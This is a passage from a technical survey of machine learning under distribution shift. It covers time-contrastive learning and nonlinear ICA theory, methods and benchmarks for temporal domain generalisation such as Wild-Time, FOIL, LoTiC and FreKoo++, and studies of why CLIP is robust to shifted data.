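Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this idea into a training method for neural networks, time-contrastive learning (TCL). It needs no labels except the order of the data:

1. Cut the series into segments, for example of equal length, and number them.
2. Label each observation with the number of its segment.
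3. Train a network to predict this number from a single observation. The last hidden layer gives the features h(x), and a linear classifier on top of it names the segment.
4. Discard the classifier and apply ordinary linear ICA to the features.

The reason this recovers the sources lies in what a perfect classifier computes. Its score for segment τ, compared with the first segment, is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability densities of x in the two segments. Hyvärinen and Morioka assume that in segment τ, the density of each source has the form

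log p_τ(z_i) = λ_i(τ) · q(z_i) − constant

Here q is a fixed function, and λ_i(τ) is a number that changes from segment to segment. For a Gaussian source with a changing variance, q(z) is −z²/2 and λ is 1 divided by the variance.

The density of x also contains a term for how much f stretches or compresses space around each point. This term is normally hard to calculate, but f is the same in every segment, so the term cancels when one segment is compared with another. What remains is

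w_τ · h(x) = Σ_i [λ_i(τ) − λ_i(1)] · q(z_i) + constant

where w_τ contains the classifier's weights for segment τ. There is one such equation for each segment. If the segments differ in enough ways, the equations can be solved for the sources, and the theorem follows:

q(z) = A · h(x) + d

Here q(z) is the list of all the q(z_i), A is an invertible matrix and d is a list of constants. Linear ICA then finds A, apart from the order and scale of the sources.

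The theorem requires as many features as sources, unlimited data and a network that reaches the best possible classifier. The sources must also vary enough that, in a table of the differences λ_i(τ) − λ_i(1) with a row for each segment and a column for each source, no column is a weighted sum of the others. The row for the first segment contains only zeros, so n sources need at least n + 1 segments, or 21 segments for 20 sources. Sources that don't change break this rule, but Hyvärinen and Morioka show that a network with fewer features can still recover the sources that do change.

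The inputs of the running regression only just satisfy the condition. They are mixtures of two independent components, X1, with variance s, and the difference X2 − X1, with variance s + 1. If s is 10, 15 and 20 in three segments, the λ of the difference changes 0.85 times as much as the λ of X1 from the first segment to the second, and 0.87 times as much from the first to the third. If these two ratios were equal, the theorem wouldn't apply. Since they are nearly equal, separating the two components would take a very large amount of data.

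Even when all the conditions hold, the method recovers q(z) rather than z itself. For a Gaussian source, q(z) is essentially the square of z, so the method cannot distinguish 3 from −3. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that the signs can be recovered in this case because f is invertible, but they warn that the procedure in their proof may be very hard to carry out. Even then, each source is known only up to a stretching of its scale that preserves the order of its values.

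They tested TCL on simulated mixtures of 20 sources, with a random neural network as the mixing function. When the mixing was nonlinear, TCL recovered q(z) reasonably well, while the three comparison methods failed. The results improved with more segments and got worse with more layers in the mixing network.

They also used recordings of the magnetic fields produced by brain activity in nine volunteers. The network learned ten features from 12.5-second segments of sessions in which the volunteers were resting. A simple classifier then used these features in other sessions to tell whether a volunteer was receiving a sound, an image, a touch or no stimulus. Its accuracy was consistently higher with TCL features than with those of the other methods, and networks with three or four layers did better than those with one. The classifier was trained on labelled data from the same kind of session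 as its test data, so this shows that the features were useful, but not that they were the true sources or would help under a new shift.

In this experiment, a classifier trained to distinguish all segments from all sessions mainly learned artificial differences between the recordings, so the researchers gave each person and session a separate classifier on top of the shared features. Learning such differences is a practical risk because training with TCL encourages any feature that helps identify when an observation was recorded, including gradual sensor drift.

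### Stationary series and hidden states

Permutation-contrastive learning, which Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced in 2017, uses the dependence between successive observations in a stationary series, whose distribution stays the same over time. As *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) describes it, a network learns to distinguish data in their original order from data in a random order. To do this well, it has to learn how each source depends on its own past.

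This requires every source to depend strongly enough on its past, in a way that isn't too similar to a Gaussian process. For example, if two Gaussian sources have equal variances and the same dependence on their past, both remain true after a rotation, and the rotated sources are still independent, so the order of the data doesn't help identify the original sources. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) treats two successive observations as two views of the same sources, and also allows each view to have its own mixing function.

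Permutation-contrastive learning can find hidden variables in stationary time series, where TCL would find nothing. But correlations in a stationary series don't change, so, like data from a single environment, the series provides no evidence about which correlations will last.

TCL has a different weakness, its arbitrary segments. Suppose that a system switches back and forth between five states. Cutting the series into hundreds of equal segments gives the network hundreds of labels for five distributions, and many segments will contain a mixture of states. Hälvä and Hyvärinen (2020), in *Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA*, therefore treat the state as another hidden variable. In a hidden Markov model, the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Training alternates between two steps:

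1. Use the current model to estimate the probability of each state at each time.
2. Given these probabilities, update the distribution of the sources in each state, the probabilities of switching, and the network that recovers the sources from the observations.

Their theorem requires the number of states to be known and to be at least

N · V + 1

where N is the number of sources and V is the number of quantities that vary for each source. If both the mean and the variance change, V is 2, so five sources need 11 states. The parameters of the states also have to differ in enough independent ways, much as in TCL. For Gaussian sources whose means differ between states, the theorem recovers the sources themselves up to a linear transformation, rather than their squares.

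The next state must also depend on the current one. Otherwise, the observations would be i.i.d. draws from a mixture of states, and the proof would fail. Shuffling the series would have the same effect.

Hälvä and Hyvärinen tested the method on simulated series of 100,000 steps with five sources and 11 states. It recovered the sources better than TCL at every level of nonlinearity. TCL used segments of 500 steps, the best of the five lengths they tried, but the system changed state every 100 steps on average, so a typical segment contained about five changes. The method almost always identified the correct state when the mixing was linear, compared with about 80% of the time with a two-layer mixing network and 68% with four layers. The method assumed exactly the model that generated the data, including the correct number of states, which gave it an advantage over TCL that it might not have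 on real data.

### From segment labels to environment labels

Khemakhem and colleagues prove a more general result in which the segment number is just one example of an additional observed variable, u. Their model is

p(x, z | u) = p(x | z) · p(z | u)

The variable u may affect the distribution of the sources, but not how they produce the observations. The sources must be independent given u. Besides a segment number, u could be the previous observation in a series, a class label or the hospital that recorded the example. The theorem applies in the same way to segments of a time series and recorded environments. It also allows noise in the observations and fewer sources than observed variables.

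Like TCL, the method recovers linear mixtures of functions of the individual sources. In many cases the mixing just reorders the sources, but not if u shifts only their means. *Learning Unknown Intervention Targets in Structural Causal Models from Heterogeneous Data* (2023) uses a similar contrastive approach to find which variables an intervention changed, with environments in place of time segments.

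The variation these theorems require may be easier to find in a long time series than in a set of recorded environments. For example, the hidden Markov theorem would require 21 states for ten sources whose means and variances both change. A year of sensor readings might include that many states, but few medical datasets come from 21 hospitals.

The requirement that u not affect the mixing is restrictive in practice. A hospital with older patients may satisfy it, because only the distribution of the sources differs, but a hospital with a different scanner violates it, because the same organ then produces a different image. A camera lens that gradually gets dirty also violates it.

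*I Don't Need u* (2021) also lists practical conditions for training the neural network that Khemakhem and colleagues propose. The network must be able to represent any function, its approximate distribution over the hidden variables must be able to match the true one, the data must be infinite, and training must find the global optimum. No real experiment meets all of these conditions, so the theorem shows what the data can determine in principle but doesn't guarantee that a trained network has found it.

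### From recovered variables to a predictor

The identifiability theorems support Teney and colleagues' view that non-stationary data can supply what i.i.d. examples lack, but they concern hidden variables and involve no label to predict. They also don't show how to use the recovered variables to build a predictor that works under a new shift.

One of these is choosing which variables to use. Suppose a method has perfectly recovered the two independent components of the inputs in the running regression, X1 and the difference X2 − X1. The best linear predictor of Y at s = 10 still uses the spurious component, giving X1 a weight of 1 and X2 − X1 a weight of 0.91. This is the same predictor that ERM learns from the original inputs, and it fails just as badly when somebody sets X2 to one million.

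The analyst still has to compare how the components relate to the label over time. As s rises, the weight on X1 stays at 1, while the weight on the difference increases from 0.91 to 0.95. A method such as IRM could use this contrast to keep X1 and drop the difference. This would again require the assumption that a relation that stayed the same during the training period will stay the same afterwards.

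The remaining ambiguities can interfere with this comparison. If a method recovers only the squares of the two components, the average of Y is zero for every combination of the squares, because positive and negative values of Y are equally likely. The recovered features are then useless for predicting Y, although they satisfy the theorem. If each component has an unknown nonlinear scale, a test that assumes linear relations, such as the one in sequential ICP, may reject the right variable.

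The network that recovers the components also has to work on the new data. During training, the difference between X2 and X1 has a standard deviation between 3.3 and 4.6. After the intervention, the difference itself is close to one million. The theorem assumes unlimited data from the training conditions, but it doesn't determine what the network computes for inputs that never occur under those conditions. The intervention also breaks the assumption that the components are independent, because it makes the difference exactly 1,000,000 − X1. In this linear example, the correct formula for extracting X1 would still work, but a neural network that had learned to approximate the formula only within the training range might fail.

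## Predicting the future when the data keep drifting

Temporal domain generalisation means training on dated batches of data to predict well on later ones. The training batches come from distributions P_1, …, P_T, and the aim is a low error on P_τ for some later date τ. The learner may be given τ, but it gets no examples from after T, labelled or unlabelled. Dates can also provide evidence about causes, but here they only need to improve predictions.

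A learner can use the dates to keep only the relations that stayed the same in the past, or to work out how the best predictor has been changing and extend that change into the future. Suppose s in the running regression is 10 in the first year, 20 in the second and 30 in the third. The stable rule, "predict X1", has an error of 30 in the third year. Extending the trend gives weights of about 0.03 on X1 and 0.97 on X2, and an error of 0.97. Extrapolation is far more accurate if the drift continues, but it fails completely if somebody sets X2 to one million.

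### A boundary that rotates

In some problems, no useful relationship between features and labels stays the same over time. Suppose the inputs are points spread evenly around a centre. A straight line through the centre separates the positive points (+1) from the negative ones (−1), and the line turns by 18° every year. Over a full turn of 20 years, each point is positive for ten years and negative for ten. If the points that share a feature value had the same average label every year, that average would be zero, so the feature would be useless for prediction.

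This may not be visible in a short record. Over five years of data, the line turns by only 72°, and 60% of the points keep the same label throughout, although those labels will change later.

The table compares three rules trained on those five years. The pooled rule is the line from the middle year, which is the best single rule for all five years together. The extrapolated rule turns the latest line by another 18° for each year ahead. In the last three columns, the line starts turning back as soon as training ends.

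| Rule | 1 year ahead | 3 years | 5 years | Reversed, 1 year | Reversed, 3 years | Reversed, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 30% | 50% | 70% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Latest year | 10% | 30% | 50% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Extrapolated | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 100% |

Extrapolation makes no errors if the rotation continues, but it gets every point wrong five years after a reversal. The training data are the same in both cases, so the choice between these rules depends on what the analyst knows about the process that turns the line.

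Extrapolation also amplifies noise. If the estimate of each year's line has a random error of 5° and the analyst extends the difference between the last two years, the extrapolated line has a random error of about 11°. When the true line moves by 18° a year, this is still better than using the latest line, which is typically off by about 19°. But when the true line moves by only 2° a year, the latest line is typically off by about 5°, so extrapolation is less accurate. A trend fitted through more years would be less noisy, if the drift was steady throughout.

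### Accuracy on later data in Wild-Time

For real data, the standard early benchmark comes from Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*. It has six tasks from five datasets:

- Telling the gender of American pupils from yearbook photographs (training on 1930–1969, testing on 1970–2013).
- Classifying land use from satellite images (2002–2015, then 2016–2017).
- Predicting hospital readmission within 15 days, and deaths in hospital, from the same patient records (2008–2013, then 2014–2019).
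- Sorting news headlines into 11 categories (2012–2015, then 2016–2018).
- Sorting preprints from 2007–2022 into 172 subjects by title.

The researchers treated overlapping windows of consecutive dates as environments so that they could apply methods such as IRM. They also tested continual learning, which trains one network on each period in turn. The simplest version is fine-tuning, and others limit changes to important weights or replay stored examples. The table gives accuracy, except for deaths, where it gives the AUC as a percentage. The first column uses held-out examples from the training years, and the others use the test years.

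| Task | ERM, training years | ERM | IRM | CORAL | Fine-tuning in time order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 98.0 | 79.5 | 80.5 | 77.5 | 82.0 |
| Satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 45.0 | 49.4 | 44.3 |
| Readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 56.5 | 57.3 | 62.2 |
| Deaths | 90.9 | 72.9 | 76.2 | 78.0 | 63.4 |
| Headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 70.1 | 69.6 |
| Preprints | 53.8 | 45.9 | 35.8 | 42.3 | 50.3 |

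ERM lost between 4 and 18 points on the later data, with an average loss of 11.5. (The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%, which is more than these figures imply.) Neither IRM nor CORAL was reliably better than ERM. Their clearest gains were in predicting deaths, but ERM's result there varied by about 9 points between runs, so even those gains are uncertain.

One possible reason is that neighbouring windows share most of their data, so comparing them reveals little when the drift is slow. In other tasks, the relation between inputs and labels may have changed. "Neural network attack", for example, was a computer security phrase before it became common in machine learning.

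Fine-tuning in time order helped most with preprints, where it beat ERM by 4.4 points. Yao and colleagues explain that this training favours the most recent periods. That helps when the near future resembles the recent past. But fine-tuning was about 10 points worse than ERM on the satellite images and in predicting deaths.

### Forecasting from what has stayed stable

In time-series forecasting, the input is a window of past values and the target is the next stretch of the series. Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Series Forecasting for Out-of-Distribution Generalization Using Invariant Learning*, point out two obstacles to using invariance here: few such datasets come with environment labels, and the target usually depends on things missing from the input, such as a new epidemic or a policy change. If those influences are more common in some periods than in others, even the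 true causes in the input will not have a stable relation to the target.

Their method, FOIL, assumes that the unobserved influences Z only rescale and shift the part of the target that the input determines:

Y = α(Z) · (predictable part) + β(Z)

Both α and β must stay constant within one forecast. FOIL therefore rescales the actual and predicted values in each forecast separately to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before comparing them. If flu cases over three weeks are 10, 20 and 30, a forecast of 100, 200 and 300 has no error on this measure because its shape is right. FOIL also adds an ordinary squared-error term, with a weight the analyst chooses, to keep the forecasts at a realistic level.

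Like HRM, FOIL then alternates between inferring environments and training the network:

1. Keep the network's features fixed and train a separate final layer for each environment.
2. Assign each example to the environment whose layer predicts it best, then let neighbouring examples vote, so that examples close together in time usually end up in the same environment.
3. Train the network on the rescaled error, with a penalty on the variance of this error across environments.

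On weekly flu data, FOIL divided the examples into one environment with mostly winter weeks and one with mostly summer weeks. The weeks of the 2009 flu pandemic contributed more to the winter environment. This division is plausible, but if winter is inherently harder to forecast, the penalty in step 3 has the same weakness as V-REx.

The researchers tested FOIL on exchange rates, flu and two series of electricity transformer temperatures. The table gives the squared error with Informer as the forecasting network. RevIN, one of the competing methods, rescales each input window to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then reverses the rescaling on the forecast. IRM used equal stretches of time as its environments.

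| Method | Exchange rates | Flu | Transformer 1 | Transformer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.782 | 3.974 | 0.965 | 3.070 |
| IRM | 0.716 | 3.608 | 0.495 | 2.910 |
| RevIN | 0.169 | 1.350 | 0.108 | 0.236 |
| IRM and RevIN | 0.160 | 1.328 | 0.105 | 0.234 |
| FOIL | 0.136 | 1.047 | 0.088 | 0.210 |

Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues report that FOIL improves on a plain forecasting network by up to 85%. However, RevIN achieves most of that improvement without any environments, and adding IRM to it helps little. FOIL's error was 9% to 13% below that of the best competitor on each dataset. Removing the rescaled error hurt FOIL more than removing the inferred environments, so handling changes in level and scale seems to matter more here than finding invariant features.

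Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TIFO*, look for stability in the frequencies of a series instead. Their method splits each training window into waves of different frequencies and measures how strong each wave is. It then computes a stability score for each frequency:

score = average strength across windows / standard deviation of the strength

In TIFO, a daily cycle whose strength averages 10 and varies by about 1 scores 10, while a wave with the same average that varies by 10 scores 1. Small neural networks turn the scores into a weight for each frequency, and the forecasting model receives the reweighted series. The weights are the same for every window, so if a cycle that was stable during training later changes, TIFO keeps giving it the same weight.

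Piao and colleagues tested TIFO on seven datasets covering electricity, traffic and weather. Their largest gain was on one of the four electrical-transformer datasets, where TIFO cut the squared error of a network called iTransformer from 0.633 to 0.283. But RevIN reached 0.294 on the same data. Across the seven datasets, TIFO's error with iTransformer was 0.4% to 6% below that of the best competing method.

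The stability scores may contribute little to this. When the researchers replaced them with random numbers, the average absolute error of one forecasting model rose only from 0.371 to 0.379, a small change given standard deviations of about 0.03. TIFO also made the waves' strengths more similar between training and test data, but a filter that erased a wave would do the same.

### Extending the change in the model

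Extrapolation methods track how the model itself changes from one period to the next. A neural network has millions of weights and a dataset may cover only ten or twenty periods, so these methods first reduce the change to a few numbers.

*Averaged expert models.* Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, build the future model from past ones. Their method, TEA, has four steps:

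1. Train a base model on all periods with ERM.
2. Fine-tune it on one period after another, from the newest to the oldest, while limiting how far the weights move. The result is one "expert" model per period.
3. Summarise the differences between the experts and the base model with a few coordinates, and forecast each coordinate with a standard time-series model.
4. Average the experts' weights, giving more influence to experts closer to the forecast point.

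The influence of an expert at distance d is proportional to (d_max − d)^r, where d_max is the largest distance and r controls how strongly the method favours the closest experts. With three experts at distances 1, 2 and 3 and r = 1, their shares of the total influence are two thirds, one third and zero.

TEA forecasts a point in the future, but its final model is always a mixture of past models. In the rotating example, a mixture of lines from the past five years can't lie beyond the latest line, so TEA could at best match the latest-year rule.

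The researchers tested TEA on four Wild-Time tasks, rotated digits and two collections of dated photographs. Its average accuracy on later periods was 75.8%, compared with 72.7% for ERM. The expert for the latest period reached 74.1% on its own, which is almost half of the improvement over ERM. To see how much the order of the periods mattered, the researchers shuffled them. On Yearbook, shuffling lowered TEA's accuracy only from 96.0% to 95.5%, still above ERM's 88.5%, so most of the gain there did not depend on any trend. On satellite images, shuffling removed 1.6 of the 2.7 points that TEA had gained.

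*Low-dimensional weight updates.* Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, adapt large pretrained models. They start from LoRA, a common technique that leaves a model's original weights alone and adds a product of two thin matrices, B·A. Their method, LoTiC, puts a small square matrix between them and lets only that matrix change with time:

update at time t = B · F_t · A, with F_t = exp(tW)

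LoTiC learns B, A and W during training, then computes the update for a future date by using a later t. If W is a 2-by-2 matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ω and −ω off the diagonal, exp(tW) is a rotation by the angle ω·t. LoTiC can therefore represent a steady rotation exactly, but it would need a new W if the rotation reversed.

In two of the paper's six datasets, the data rotate steadily. In one, two interlocking crescents of points ("moons") turn by 18° per period, with 15 periods for training and the next five for testing. The other does the same with handwritten digits. The table gives error rates on future periods for the smallest pretrained model used with each dataset.

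| Dataset | ERM | TEA | LoTiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating moons | 18.5% | 21.8% | 0.6% |
| Rotating digits | 20.0% | 18.7% | 8.6% |
| Yearbook | 13.8% | 14.4% | 9.3% |
| Headlines | 29.2% | 30.1% | 28.4% |
| Preprints | 54.1% | 53.4% | 51.8% |

In the sixth dataset, the task is to continue news articles, and LoTiC improved a score for overlap with the real text by up to 16% over the best baseline. Across all datasets and model sizes, LoTiC was the best of nine methods in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception was sorting preprints with an 8-billion-parameter model, where fine-tuning in time order had an error of 41.8% and LoTiC had 42.6%. LoTiC's gains were large where the drift was a rotation and much smaller for headlines and preprints.

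TEA beat ERM in seven of the 15 comparisons and lost in five. This is weaker than the result in the original TEA paper, but Cai and colleagues applied TEA only to the LoRA weights, whereas the original version adjusts the whole network.

*Spectral dynamics.* Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FreKoo++*, allow for cycles as well as trends. They compress the model's weights in each period into a short list of numbers and describe how this list moves as a sum of terms of the form

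a · exp(σt) · cos(ωt + phase)

where σ is the rate of growth or decay and ω is the frequency. Slow, lasting terms continue into the future. Fast or short-lived terms are more likely to be noise, so the method freezes them at their last value. Because the formula applies at any t, the periods don't have to be evenly spaced.

Yu and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error. If no term grows over time, the error in the extended part increases at most in proportion to the time since training ended. For example, if the rotating line's estimated rotation is 17° a year instead of 18°, the rule is wrong for 5.6% of points after ten years and 28% after fifty. If some terms grow, the bound grows exponentially. The proof assumes that the same terms continue to describe the future, so it doesn't cover a reversal.

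The table shows results on data with irregular dates. The first three rows give error rates, and the last two give average absolute errors.

| Dataset | ERM | Latest period only | IRM | Best competitor | FreKoo++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating moons | 13.5% | 55.7% | 15.6% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| Rotating digits | 6.6% | 74.2% | 8.6% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| Yearbook | 8.6% | 11.3% | 8.3% | 6.1% | 5.4% |
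| Cyclones | 18.7 | 22.3 | 18.0 | 16.2 | 16.0 |
| Houses | 19.9 | 20.6 | 19.8 | 9.0 | 8.8 |

IRM did slightly worse than ERM on the rotating moons, as expected when no useful invariant predictor exists. The best competitors also extrapolate, so most of FreKoo++'s advantage over ERM comes from modelling the change at all, and less from how it does so. On a sixth dataset, of Twitter posts, FreKoo++ reached an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.54 for ERM and 0.71 for the best competitor. When the dates were evenly spaced, an older version, FreKoo, still did better on two of seven datasets.

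### What a sound test requires

Results from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same dataset. ERM's error on Yearbook was 20.5% in *Wild-Time*, 13.8% in the LoTiC paper, 11.5% in the TEA paper and 8.6% in the FreKoo++ paper, because the networks and data preparation differed. A method's gain is therefore meaningful only relative to baselines from the same paper.

A test also has to follow strict time order, which is difficult with pretrained models. Cai and colleagues' largest model is from the Llama 3 family, which Meta released in 2024, and the test headlines are from 2016 to 2018, so its pretraining text may well include some of those articles. With this model, ERM had an error of 19.3% on the headlines, compared with 29.2% for the smallest model. The larger model would do better anyway, but some of the difference could come from pretraining on text from the test period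 or later.

Researchers must also choose all settings, including which version of a model to use, without looking at future data. On Yearbook, LoTiC's error was 9.3% with the matrix exponential, 11.5% when a small network computed F_t from the date, and 12.9% with a recurrent network. Yao and colleagues chose settings using random held-out examples from the training years, which is fair but favours models that predict the past well. A method closer to the real task would be to hide the last few training periods, choose the settings that predict them best, and then retrain on all the training data.

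Testing on one future period is not enough, because a method can be right about the next period and wrong about later ones. Cai and colleagues found this when they applied Koodos, an earlier extrapolation method, to LoRA weights. On the rotating moons, it was accurate one period ahead, but then its decision boundary stopped rotating. *Wild-Time* includes a more demanding test that trains a model up to each date in turn and scores it on the next several. Starting from many dates also makes it less likely that one unusual year decides the result.

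Finally, the comparison should include a model retrained on recent data, since new labels often arrive while a model is in use. In the rotating example, a model retrained every year on only the latest year's data has an error of 10% every year, whichever way the line turns. A model that extrapolates the change between the last two years has no error while the rotation continues, 20% in the first year after a reversal, and none again after that. With yearly labels and no noise, extrapolation has the lower average error as long as reversals are more than two years apart. But if no labels arrive for five years and the rotation reverses once, at the start, the extrapolating model is wrong about every point by the end.

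## Varied data in pretraining and reinforcement learning

Developers of large models usually pool data from as many sources as they can and train on it all at once, without recording which environment each example came from or applying an invariance penalty. Broad data can still help by weakening spurious correlations and covering conditions that a narrower dataset would leave out. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, a program can supply similar variety by generating thousands of levels or tasks.

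### What made CLIP robust

CLIP, the pretrained model that recognised most of the human, animal and cartoon actions in Dong and colleagues' benchmark, learned from 400 million images and their captions. Its contrastive loss pulls the representation of each image towards that of its caption. To classify a new image, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. Models trained on ImageNet typically lose 12 percentage points of accuracy on the newer ImageNet-V2, while CLIP loses about 6.

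Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible reasons: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions used in training, the phrases used in testing, and the contrastive loss. A more accurate model usually does better on shifted data too, so they had to separate robustness from accuracy. They fitted a curve β that predicts the accuracy of ImageNet-trained models under a shift from their accuracy on ImageNet, and measured how far other models rise above it:

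effective robustness = accuracy under the shift − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

Earlier research had already ruled out size alone, because training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

Fang and colleagues tested whether captions explain CLIP's robustness by recovering the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one model on the images with this text and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The two models were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than the original CLIP.

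They then did the reverse with YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce robust models. They first trained a network on the images alone, using a contrastive loss that compares altered copies of the same image, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% of images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. The table compares it with a CLIP model trained on the full captions.

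| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then class labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Changing the test phrases made CLIP more robust only by making it less accurate, and mixing in random guesses would have the same effect. Training on ImageNet images with contrastive methods gave little or no effective robustness. That leaves the distribution of the training images as the main cause of CLIP's robustness.

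Fang and colleagues say that diversity is the important property of this distribution. Their experiments give more direct evidence that the distribution matters than that its diversity does, because ImageNet and YFCC-15M differ in many ways and no experiment varied diversity alone.

### New to the model, or only to the benchmark?

One explanation of CLIP's results is that it learned features that work in new domains by training on varied images. Another is that its training data, collected from the web, included sketches, paintings and cartoons, so the tests that were OOD for ImageNet models are not OOD for CLIP.

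Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the second explanation with LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They used a version with about 200 million images, added ImageNet's training set, and removed the images most similar to the test set:

1. Measure the similarity of two images by comparing their representations in an existing CLIP model.
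2. For each test image, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set.
3. Delete every LAION image that is more similar to the test image than that one.

For a test set of black-and-white sketches, this removed 8.3 million images. A CLIP model trained on the rest classified 44.8% of the sketches correctly, compared with 50.2% before the deletion. ImageNet-trained models that match CLIP on ordinary photographs would be expected to score about 14%. Close matches to the test images therefore explained only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point lead.

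However, the procedure left many other drawings in the training data. A sketch of a cat could stay even if the test contained sketches of dogs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore tried to remove the style altogether. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous cases, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. Using these classifiers, they found that at least 6.4% of the images in a dataset pruned by the earlier method were renditions.

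They then trained CLIP models on datasets of equal size, about 57 million images each. The table gives accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong style.

| Training images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

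Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. At every dataset size from 4 million to 57 million images, models trained only on natural images were about 40% as accurate on most rendition tests as models trained on the same number of random LAION images, so adding more natural images did not close the gap.

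Natural images still helped somewhat, since models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Together, the two experiments suggest that CLIP needs training images in the same style as the test images, but not close copies of them. It may be able to recognise a sketch of a dog by combining what it learned from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs.

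### Combining familiar styles and objects

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on datasets of similar size but with different mixtures of natural images, clip art, infographics, paintings, doodles and sketches. They always tested the models on sketches of the same object classes, but the models had to choose from a longer list of classes.

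| Training data | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only natural images | 19.5% |
| Natural images, and sketches of other classes on the list | 19.2% |
| Natural images, and sketches of classes not on the list | 27.1% |
| Natural images and other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, and sketches of other classes on the list | 28.1% |
| The same, and sketches of classes not on the list | 36.9% |
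| Natural images, other styles, and sketches that include the test classes | 44.3% |

Adding other styles raised accuracy by 10.6 points, although the training data included no sketches from the test domain. The model generalised to a new style without environment labels, but the gain closed less than half of the gap to a model trained on sketches of the test classes.

Adding sketches of other classes on the list slightly lowered accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned that a sketch in the test probably shows one of the classes sketched in training. Adding sketches of classes that were not possible answers avoided this problem and helped. So adding a new domain that covers only some of the classes can create a spurious correlation between style and class.

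The approach failed with the doodles, which came from the Quickdraw collection. A model trained on doodles of some classes and on all the other styles recognised 50.7% of doodles from those classes, but only 1.7% of doodles from the remaining classes. The network processed doodles more separately from other styles, which may explain why knowledge of the objects did not carry over.

Ordinary classifiers also improved when Kempf and colleagues added more styles, but CLIP still performed better. Richer captions may explain the difference. If they do, language matters somewhat more than Fang and colleagues concluded.

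### Tests outside the pretraining data

Many methods evaluated on DomainBed now start from a model like CLIP, so contamination can affect their results too. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) sorted the test images of five DomainBed datasets by how closely a pretrained model matched each image to its correct label. After fine-tuning on the training domains, accuracy rose from almost zero on the worst-matched images to almost perfect on the best-matched ones. Every method tested did poorly on the badly matched images, and recent methods did no better than older ones.

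This shows that fine-tuning on several domains rarely corrected what pretraining had got wrong. The difficult images may not have come from domains the model had never seen, because ambiguous or mislabelled images can also match their labels badly. Whether the pretraining data contained a similar image was a much weaker predictor of accuracy.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) simulates unseen domains by making CLIP forget some domains. Its results suggest that models may need different fine-tuning methods for data they have never seen. But forgetting data is an imperfect substitute for never having seen it, since a network that has unlearned sketches may still keep features it learned from them.

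*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) instead uses test images that are unlikely to occur on the web. The older ImageNet-C benchmark adds distortions such as blur and noise, which are common in web images. LAION-C has six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles that each show another picture, or covering it with stickers. The images belong to 16 broad classes. The table shows the accuracy of one large model, pretrained on two billion web images and fine-tuned on ImageNet, before and after further training on the same distortions.

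| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of other pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Digital glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The distorted images evidently still contained enough information to recognise most objects, but the model had not learned to use it. Even so, the best of 58 models did about as well as the best of 19 people on the first three distortions and much better on the other three. Li and colleagues see this as real progress in handling unexpected images. The comparison supports that view, though the best model for each distortion came from a larger group than the best person did. Models may also succeed by using the background, which would help less if the background changed too.

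More data do not help with every shift, either. *MicroCLIP* (2026), a study of image-text models for microscopy, increased its microscopy training data from 25% to 100% of its collection. Accuracy rose from 60.4% to 67.0% under compositional shift but fell on new cell lines and new image sources. In another comparison, balancing the composition of the training data raised accuracy on new cell lines from 25.4% to 31.5%. The composition of the data can therefore matter more than the number of images.

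### Game levels as environments

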